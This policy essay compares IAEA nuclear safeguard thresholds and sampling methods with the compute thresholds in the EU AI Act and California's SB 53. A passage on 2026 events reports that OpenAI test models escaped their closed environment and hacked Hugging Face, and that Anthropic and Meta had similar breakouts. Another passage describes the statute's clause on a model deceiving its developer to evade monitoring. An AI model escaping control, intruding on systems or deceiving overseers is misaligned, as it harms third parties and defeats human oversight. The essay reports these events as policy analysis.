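# Numerical thresholds as stand-ins for obligations in verification regimes

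## What numerical thresholds do in verification

In a verification regime, inspectors or regulators check whether states or companies are keeping a promise. Promises about a purpose or a risk are hard to check because no instrument measures either one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them, so they must not divert the uranium and plutonium in their civilian industries to bombs. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies that offer the most capable AI models must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. Both regimes rely on quantities that inspectors can measure or regulators can ask for, such as the weight of a state's plutonium or the number of arithmetic operations a company used to train a model.

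A rule's underlying concern is the harm or breach it exists to prevent or detect. A proxy is the measurable quantity that officials check in its place, and a threshold is the value of the proxy at which a legal or inspection consequence follows. Lawmakers usually get from the concern to the number through intermediate phrases, each a little more measurable than the one before, and somebody has to make a choice at every step.

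### From the treaty to kilograms and weeks

In Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA), each state without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards. These are technical checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meant to prevent the "diversion" of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reads diversion as any use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, so nobody has to show that the material left a building. This makes the duty broad and breaches very hard to observe, since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon and will at best find hints of one.

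The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model agreement for these inspections. Paragraph 19 lets the IAEA's Board of Governors report a state to the UN Security Council when the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the Board need not prove that a bomb programme exists. Carlson stresses that the Board also cannot infer guilt merely from a lack of information. In his view, it needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not.

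Paragraph 28 sets the technical objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It gives no figures in kilograms, days or percentages, although the negotiators had in effect chosen a method that needs them. Under the next two paragraphs, inspectors are to rely chiefly on material accountancy. For each accounting area, they must state the material unaccounted for, which is the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, and the limits of accuracy.

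IAEA officials supplied the missing figures during the 1970s. In a booklet with data up to 1982, the IAEA explained that it had to set figures for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm, which it collectively called detection goals. It wrote that such figures "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy enters into the choice.

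The kilogram thresholds come from the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists the SQ for plutonium as 8 kg. For uranium, the SQ depends on enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched and sets its SQ at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Below 20%, the SQ is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would first have to process the material further. Critics dispute these values. Cochran and Paine argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium* that they should be cut eightfold.

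The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within a time of the same order as a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, estimated at about a week for plutonium metal and up to a year for natural uranium. Where inspectors check a random sample, the booklet gives a target of a 90–95% chance of detection and a less than 5% chance of a false alarm. The IAEA now sets its target detection probability in a separate plan for each state.

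An invented example shows how these figures become work for an inspector. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and suppose that inspectors always recognise an emptied can when they measure it. A state that wants one SQ must empty four. If inspectors pick *n* cans at random, the chance that they overlook all four is

(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)(98 − *n*)(97 − *n*) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97).

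The chance drops below 5% once *n* reaches 52, so a treaty clause about the purposes of governments leads, after several steps, to an instruction to measure 52 cans.

### From systemic risk to 10^25 operations

The AI Act has a shorter chain. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) apply only to models "with systemic risk". Their providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The lawmakers took systemic risk to result from particularly high capability, so the next link is "high-impact capabilities". The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and it still can't be measured directly.

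Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, officials can use benchmarks and other tests to look for high-impact capabilities. But according to the preamble, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, which is late. As a shortcut, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page).

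A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People often confuse it with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations *per second*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance would then be the car's speed. If 10,000 chips ran constantly at full speed, each performing 10^15 operations a second, they would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months. Real clusters would take longer because they do not run at full speed.

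The compute threshold creates a presumption, and the preamble calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

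California set its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, starts from "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These figures describe the size of the harm, so they don't help an official decide which companies to watch before anything has gone wrong.

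California's legislature used training compute to define which models its law covers. A foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a company that trains one is a "frontier developer". The definition does not depend on what the model can do, so exceeding California's threshold settles the model's status, while exceeding Europe's only creates a presumption about it. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

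The statute then adds a revenue test. If a frontier developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue is also a proxy, but for a developer's resources rather than the danger of its models. The California Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year, says this one is meant to reach "well-resourced" developers. A company with a very dangerous model but modest sales would have the lighter set of duties.

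### Triggers, ceilings and detection goals

All these figures look alike on the page, and it is easy to assume that they do the same work. They don't.

The compute and revenue thresholds in the two AI laws are *triggers*: extra duties begin above them. A company may cross a trigger if it accepts those duties. A *ceiling* is a limit that nobody may cross. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, sets a ceiling of 150 kilotons on the yield of each side's underground nuclear weapon tests. The IAEA's figures are *detection goals*, which specify how large a breach inspectors must be able to find, and how soon. These goals apply to the inspectorate and do not permit the inspected state to commit smaller breaches.

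Writers on AI policy do not always distinguish ceilings from triggers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling", but crossing it would lead to closer scrutiny, so it is a trigger. Existing AI law usually uses thresholds as triggers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it surveyed ties its obligations to training compute in this way, and that none bases an obligation on the computation a model uses once it is running.

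The IAEA defines diversion without any minimum amount, so 8 kg of plutonium is not an allowance, although reading it as one is the most common mistake on the nuclear side. A state that takes 80 grams for a weapon has broken its agreement just as surely as one that takes 80 kilograms, but taking more raises the chance of getting caught. In the store with 100 cans, a state that empties one can faces a 52% chance that the inspectors' sample of 52 will include it, and emptying two, or half an SQ, raises the chance that the sample will include at least one to 77%.

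Inspectors also look for losses of less than one SQ where this takes little effort. According to the booklet from the early 1980s, they counted fuel assemblies at a typical research reactor with the aim of noticing even one missing, and one assembly normally held no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. At a few large plants for low enriched uranium, the IAEA had to accept a detection goal of up to five SQs because measurement errors were too large for a lower one. A state might have taken one SQ from such a plant unnoticed, but it would still have been in breach, and evidence from elsewhere could have exposed it.

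A detection goal governs the inspectors' work, so changing it changes their workload but not what states owe under the treaty. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) estimates that if the IAEA halved the plutonium figure to 4 kg, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent.

Changing a trigger, by contrast, changes who the law covers. California requires no transparency report or incident report from a company whose largest training run took 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable its model. Even a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with its smaller models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts the exemption of smaller training runs among the key advantages of a compute threshold. Europe's presumption is less absolute, since a model with high-impact capabilities falls under the heavier duties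 whatever its compute. Below 10^25, though, someone first has to establish that the model has those capabilities.

A regime's subject matter does not determine what its numerical thresholds do. Nuclear safeguards have something close to a trigger, because a state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material, up to fixed limits, from the usual procedures. The exemption applies only to those procedures and does not permit anyone to use the material in a bomb.

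### Misses and false alarms

Because a threshold relies on a proxy, it will sometimes sort cases wrongly. A false negative is a dangerous case that the threshold misses, and a false positive is a harmless case that it catches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes both errors in thresholds for outside audits of AI companies, where dangerous companies may escape proper scrutiny and others may face audits far heavier than their real risk justifies. It adds that people differ in how much of each error they will tolerate. With the same proxy, lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better proxy or a second check.

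Under the IAEA's written standard of 90–95% detection, inspectors accept that their samples would miss 5–10% of the diversions they are looking for. The IAEA used the 5% false-alarm rate only to set sample sizes. A false alarm here means wrongly concluding that a state has broken its agreement, and the real rate was far lower because inspectors followed up anything odd before anyone drew a conclusion. The IAEA reported that its inspectors found numerous anomalies every year, mostly minor, and that investigation had found an innocent explanation for each, such as a printing mistake or a faulty instrument.

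Article 51 and the California definitions attach no error rate to their numbers, and it is hard to see how they could. Inspectors can calculate the odds of finding four empty cans among a hundred, but nobody has a list of models known to be dangerous or harmless against which to test the 10^25 threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for the state's governor, concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an "initial filter" that cheaply picks out companies for a closer look.

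When a threshold is used as a filter, a closer look can clear a false alarm but can't correct a miss, because missed cases never get one. If that were the only consideration, the threshold should be low, but the California legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and a low threshold would have caught more of them. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's opening findings that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

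Error rates also shift when people respond to the number. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management*, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target.

A proxy can fail through drift, a gap that opens between a fixed threshold and the underlying concern as technology changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of compute used in pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training, which has become a worse proxy because later training and the computation a model uses while answering have both grown in importance. Developers had good commercial reasons to make this shift even without regulation, so the failure is not an instance of the law.

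Goodhart's law should weaken a threshold most where a party can gain a dangerous capability with less of the quantity being counted. Physics limits this for nuclear weapons. A state may take plutonium in small amounts from many places, but it cannot build a bomb without fissile material. An AI developer has more freedom because it can reuse parts of existing models or let a smaller model compute for longer on each answer, and a count of training compute will include little of either.

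## Choosing what to count

A useful proxy passes four tests. First, it tracks the underlying concern, so that more of the quantity usually means more danger. Second, officials can measure it early enough to act and cheaply enough to do so in every case. Third, outsiders can check it without taking anyone's word. Fourth, a party trying to escape the rule can't easily reduce the quantity without also reducing the danger. These tests conflict, since the quantities closest to the harm are often the slowest and most expensive to measure.

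### Weighing plutonium

Fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, does well on all four, mostly because of physics. Every nuclear explosive needs it. A bomb also needs high explosives, fast electronics and skilled people, but so do mines, factories and universities, and an inspectorate that counted them would raise alarms everywhere. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have far fewer uses, and states can make them only in specialised plants.

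Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and check its radiation with a detector, so they don't have to trust the label on a can. At least in principle, they can do this before a state builds a weapon, because the state has to obtain the material first. Evasion is hard because even a skilled designer needs some plutonium, though less than a beginner does.

The weight of a country's plutonium is a poor guide to its intentions. Japan has several tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, which is hundreds of significant quantities (SQs), but no nuclear weapons. The IAEA therefore looks for missing material, so a civilian nuclear industry of any size raises concern only if its records disagree with the measurements. AI regulators have no equivalent of missing material, so they have to rely on the size of a training run alone to indicate danger.

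Material accountancy also covers only what inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors checked its declared material and found it in order. Weight was still the right thing to count, but the inspectors were not checking the buildings where the secret work took place.

### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They linked compute to risk in three steps. First, researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word-fragment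 that came next. Second, models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Third, more capable models are more useful to malicious users, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures have more serious consequences.

Each link is a tendency that researchers have observed in past models, and is less reliable than the physical relationship between plutonium and bombs. The uncertainty in each link adds to the uncertainty in the next. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for risk.

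Heim and Koessler's case for compute is stronger on the practical tests. A developer can calculate the compute before training begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. A training run that uses thousands of chips is hard to hide from the company that supplies the computers, which can confirm how much compute its customer used without learning anything about the model's design. Heim and Koessler also note that compute costs money, so a compute threshold tends to spare small developers, though this advantage has little to do with danger.

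Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. This holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". The qualification matters because improvements made after the main training run can, they report, raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Fine-tuning, the further training that produces some of those gains, usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run. An improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute would make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 10^26, but would barely increase its compute count.

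Heim and Koessler would therefore require a company that crosses the compute threshold to notify the government and test its model. Regulators would then decide which safety measures the company must take, based mostly on the test results rather than the compute figure.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere, which builds language models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, drew on the essay for a policymakers' primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The primer contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, where good evidence ties the measured quantity directly to the harm. It argues that the connection between compute and harm is weak at two points.

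The first gap is between compute and capability. Developers can improve a model without adding much compute by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it, giving it tools or inventing a better architecture. Cohere cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

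That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the number of parameters isn't the amount of compute. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the words and word-fragments in the training text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta used about 15 trillion for the small Llama model, which gives 7.2 × 10^23. So the better model was over 22 times smaller but took only about five times less compute to train. Cohere's point survives, since five times less compute still produced a better model, but the gap is much narrower. Both models were also well below 10^25, so no regulator would have treated them differently.

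Another of the primer's examples supports the argument even less. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in pictures, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. A graphics chip can do far more arithmetic than an ordinary core, so comparing the number of processors doesn't show whether the number of operations fell.

Cohere's second complaint, that capability isn't the same as risk, is harder to answer. A model's danger also depends on its training data, its users and the safeguards around it. The US government acknowledged this in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler agree that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous,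 and they leave specialised models partly to other laws.

Defenders of compute thresholds replied that Hooker had misunderstood their purpose, which is to choose models for further scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reached a similar view a year later, with more reservations about using compute at all. Neither side thinks compute measures risk well, and Cohere's proposed remedies include complementary measures and thresholds that change over time. They disagree about how often such a crude filter will miss a model that matters. In 2024 there was almost no evidence on this, partly because so few models were near the thresholds. Even in October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded California's threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

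### What else regulators could count

Regulators could test capabilities instead, since lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento are worried about what models can do. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests track risk better than compute does. But the results come late, because there must first be a model to test, and they depend on how skilfully the tester prompts the model and which tools it may use. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete as models improved. Capability tests also work poorly as a first filter, because the regulator would have to test every model to decide which ones need testing.

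"Effective compute" is a compromise between the two. It adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, so a developer who gets more out of each operation has a higher total. To calculate it, though, a regulator would need to know the training methods that companies guard most closely.

A threshold could instead count users. A flaw in a model that a hundred million people use can do more damage than the same flaw in a laboratory prototype, and companies know how many customers they have. But a model has no users before its release, so the threshold would not cover it. This gap would have been serious in 2026, when models still in internal testing broke into other companies' systems.

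Revenue at least appears in a company's accounts, and the company would have to give up sales to reduce it. But it reflects a developer's resources rather than the danger of its models. A revenue threshold alone would cover a supermarket chain and could miss a laboratory funded by investors. California uses revenue only alongside compute.

A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending has one advantage over compute. If a company finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the operations and puts the savings into more research, its compute per model falls but its spending doesn't. But spending also varies with chip prices and salaries,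 and a company can spend a great deal and still produce a mediocre model. Accountants also have some freedom in deciding what counts as research.

The newest candidate is loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of his company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed shared limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed loss as a good candidate for one such metric. In Heim and Koessler's chain, loss is one link closer to capability than compute is. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower loss from the same compute, so the loss figure reflects the improvement.

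Such improvements may have recently become large. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. The logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it describes a model after pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

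The problem is plainer with a third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, better than o3's 0.902, but scored only 137. Because a lower loss is supposed to mean a stronger model, a limit on loss sets the lowest loss a model may reach. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

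Outsiders would also struggle to check loss. Each company measures it on its own private code, so people can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could manipulate its loss. For example, they say somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". That model would presumably have a high loss, because it would predict ordinary text badly, but be no less dangerous. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

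A proxy may become less relevant when the underlying concern changes. By late 2026 officials and companies were worried about AI systems that do AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. The size of any single training run is a weak indicator of that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to the new concern, but the data are inside the companies. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor the measures. Until such evaluators are in place, outsiders cannot check them, whereas they can check compute, at least in theory.

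### Compute and the events of 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these events triggered SB 53, California's law. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, so its failure to cover these events was an embarrassing gap.

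State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Reporting threshold" could mean the compute threshold, which limits the duty to report to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or the definition of a reportable event, which does not depend on the model's size.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and the statute recognises four kinds:

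- somebody gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (its learned parameters), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

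A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars could qualify only under the clause on deception. Without such deception, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in even if the models had used ten times California's threshold.

OpenAI's request for changes fits this reading. The company asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Those amendments would change which events count and when the duties start, but would keep the 10^26 threshold.

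Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold alone for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement of December 4. Some legislative history supports him. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill in September 2025 to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

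California's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November 2026, and its recommendations would address both problems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would apply however much compute a developer uses. SB 53's definition of an incident was probably enough by itself to exclude the hack. The compute threshold also excluded it only if the two models were below that threshold. McCandlish's remark implies that they were, but outsiders can't easily confirm this because AI companies usually keep training compute secret.

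McCandlish's figures for Anthropic's own models are more direct evidence about compute. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. He also said that Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would probably cover more of its own models.

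This is some evidence against the claim that compute tracks capability. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. He also offered a guess about efficiency. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make each operation three times as productive, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. On those numbers, compute remains a real obstacle, but a model as strong as Fable could now fall almost exactly at California's threshold.

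McCandlish's disclosure also bears on whether outsiders can check compute. Heim and Koessler were right that a supplier of computers could verify a customer's use. But by McCandlish's account, many people overestimated how much compute Anthropic was using, and they found out because he told them. Somebody could set up a system to check compute, but that possibility is much weaker than having an inspector present to measure it.

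The table sorts the cases. The last two rows cover the OpenAI models that Kaplan compared, under a hypothetical rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89.

| Case | Position relative to the threshold | What is known about the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two test models, July 2026 | Below 10^26, if McCandlish is right | Broke into Hugging Face | Miss, if so |
| Claude models of 2026 below 10^26 | Below, according to Anthropic | Some advanced the frontier of capabilities | Miss, if that capability is itself dangerous |
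| Mythos and Fable | Above 10^26, on Nesov's guess | Anthropic's largest models | Probable hit |
| GPT-4.5 | Loss of about 0.876, below the permitted minimum | Capability score of 137 | False alarm, compared with o3 |
| o3 | Loss of about 0.902, above the permitted minimum | Capability score of 149 | Miss, compared with GPT-4.5 |

Several of these entries are conditional, and the one for the smaller Claude models depends on Cohere's distinction between capability and risk. California's law is about catastrophes, and a model can be among the best in the world without being likely to cause one. Cohere's objection to compute thresholds therefore partly supports them here, because a very capable model that falls below the threshold isn't automatically a miss.

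A few cases can refute a claim that something never happens, but they can't establish how often it happens. If even one of the smaller Claude models is dangerous, then not every dangerous model lies above 10^26. But suppose, generously, that the three cases under California's threshold were a random sample of dangerous models, and that the threshold missed two. The 95% confidence interval for the share of dangerous models it misses would run from about 9% to 99%, so the threshold could be a fairly good filter or a nearly useless one.

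The sample is far from random, because these cases come from two companies that decided for themselves what to reveal. None of the cases is a false alarm under California's threshold, but this doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Newspapers cover a model that hacks another company, but not a harmless model whose developer had to write a transparency report. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a compute threshold can catch too much and too little at the same time.

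## Setting the level

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous cases but requires more inspections or paperwork, so the choice depends partly on how much of that burden people will accept. The IAEA started from an estimate of how much nuclear material a bomb-maker needs. Lawmakers in Brussels and Washington had no comparable estimate for AI, so they looked at the models that existed in 2023 and set their thresholds a little below or above the largest.

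### The significant quantities

The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists a significant quantity (SQ) for each kind of material:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
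| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" materials, which means that a state could make a bomb from them without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The word "contained" in the table matters. Ordinary power-station fuel has roughly 4% uranium-235, so a state would need 1,875 kg of uranium in that form to have one SQ. (Anyone who looks up the table in Moore's article should know that it misprints uranium-235 as uranium-233 in both of the enriched-uranium entries.)

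The SQ includes an allowance for material that a bomb-maker would lose while converting and shaping it. The glossary warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Moore objects to another common reading, that the SQ is the minimum needed to build a bomb. The definition gives only an "approximate amount", which leaves open whether a smaller amount would be enough. The long argument over the SQ values is about how much smaller that amount could be.

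### Where the values came from

Cochran and Paine traced the direct-use values to a 1967 United Nations report. The IAEA cited that report for what it called "threshold amounts", the approximate quantity of material needed for a single nuclear device, including unavoidable manufacturing losses. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts, later recommended the values to the IAEA.

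An IAEA paper of 1992 linked the values to a state trying to build its first nuclear weapon. The Agency knew that established nuclear powers could build a weapon with less material, but it called these "special cases that need not be considered here". The 8 kg figure may be reasonable for a beginner working alone, but it is harder to defend for an industrial country with a large nuclear sector and good engineers, and the IAEA inspects several such countries.

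### The case for lower values

In August 1994, Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to lower the SQ to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and to 3 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. German authorities had recently seized smuggled plutonium believed to have come from Russia.

They mainly argued that the assumption about beginners was out of date. Much of the relevant knowledge had become public over fifty years, and safeguards also covered technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. They estimated that even a state with modest skills would need far less than 8 kg.

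They also thought the IAEA had adjusted its numbers in the wrong direction. The Agency had added material to account for manufacturing losses, although a bomb-maker could recover a good part of what it lost. They argued that the SQ should be considerably smaller than the amount in one bomb, because a state can take material from several places at once. This argument does not depend on any disputed estimate of what a bomb requires. If a state takes half of what it needs from each of two plants, inspectors who look for a whole bomb's worth at each plant are less likely to notice either loss.

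The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded much of the technical case in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Cochran and Paine reprinted. He told the newspaper that the Agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks."

Outside experts disagreed over how far to go. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kg, or perhaps somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1950 to 1970, thought a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake", because it wasn't clear that terrorist groups could build a bomb with so little. Mark's objection is weaker against Cochran and Paine than it first appears, because IAEA safeguards exist to catch governments, which have laboratories, money and time.

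American agencies already used lower figures at home. Moore gives the US Department of Energy's equivalent of the SQ for plutonium as 4 kg, half the IAEA's, and attributes the gap to different assumptions about the adversary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, required its strictest security for anyone holding 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. These security rules protect a store against thieves. Officials with access to the same physics chose a different number when they had a different adversary in mind, so the lower figures don't prove that 8 kg is wrong for inspections.

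In 2016, researchers compared the IAEA's values with several countries' own categories and concluded that some materials might have too little regulation while others had disproportionately tight accounting. On that view, the IAEA should reconsider the values material by material instead of making a uniform cut, and some could go up.

Journalists and politicians also use the number to estimate how many bombs a country could make from its material. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8–9 kg of plutonium, which was usually taken to be enough for one or two weapons. Cochran and Paine thought it might be enough for five or more. A value that the IAEA kept partly for budgetary reasons could therefore make a country look less dangerous than it was.

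### What a lower value would cost

Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied to Cochran and Paine in September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, and wrote that the Agency had reviewed them repeatedly. Each time, he wrote, it had considered the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and found "not sufficient justification" for a change. He did not address their estimates of how little material a bomb requires.

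A standard formula for random sampling gives an idea of that cost. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, a state has emptied *d* of them, and inspectors measure *n* that they pick at random. Any one emptied container escapes with a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so all *d* escape with a chance of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for the number of checks:

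*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

Here *d* is the number of containers that make up one SQ. The formula gives slightly more checks than needed because it doesn't account for inspectors never picking the same container twice. For the store with 100 cans of 2 kg and a 5% chance of a miss, it gives 53 checks, while the exact calculation gave 52.

In the next example, a store has 200 containers of 1 kg each, and the inspectors accept a 10% chance of a miss. The last column of the table shows what happens if they keep measuring only 50 containers.

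| SQ for plutonium | Emptied containers (*d*) | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Chance of detection with only 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
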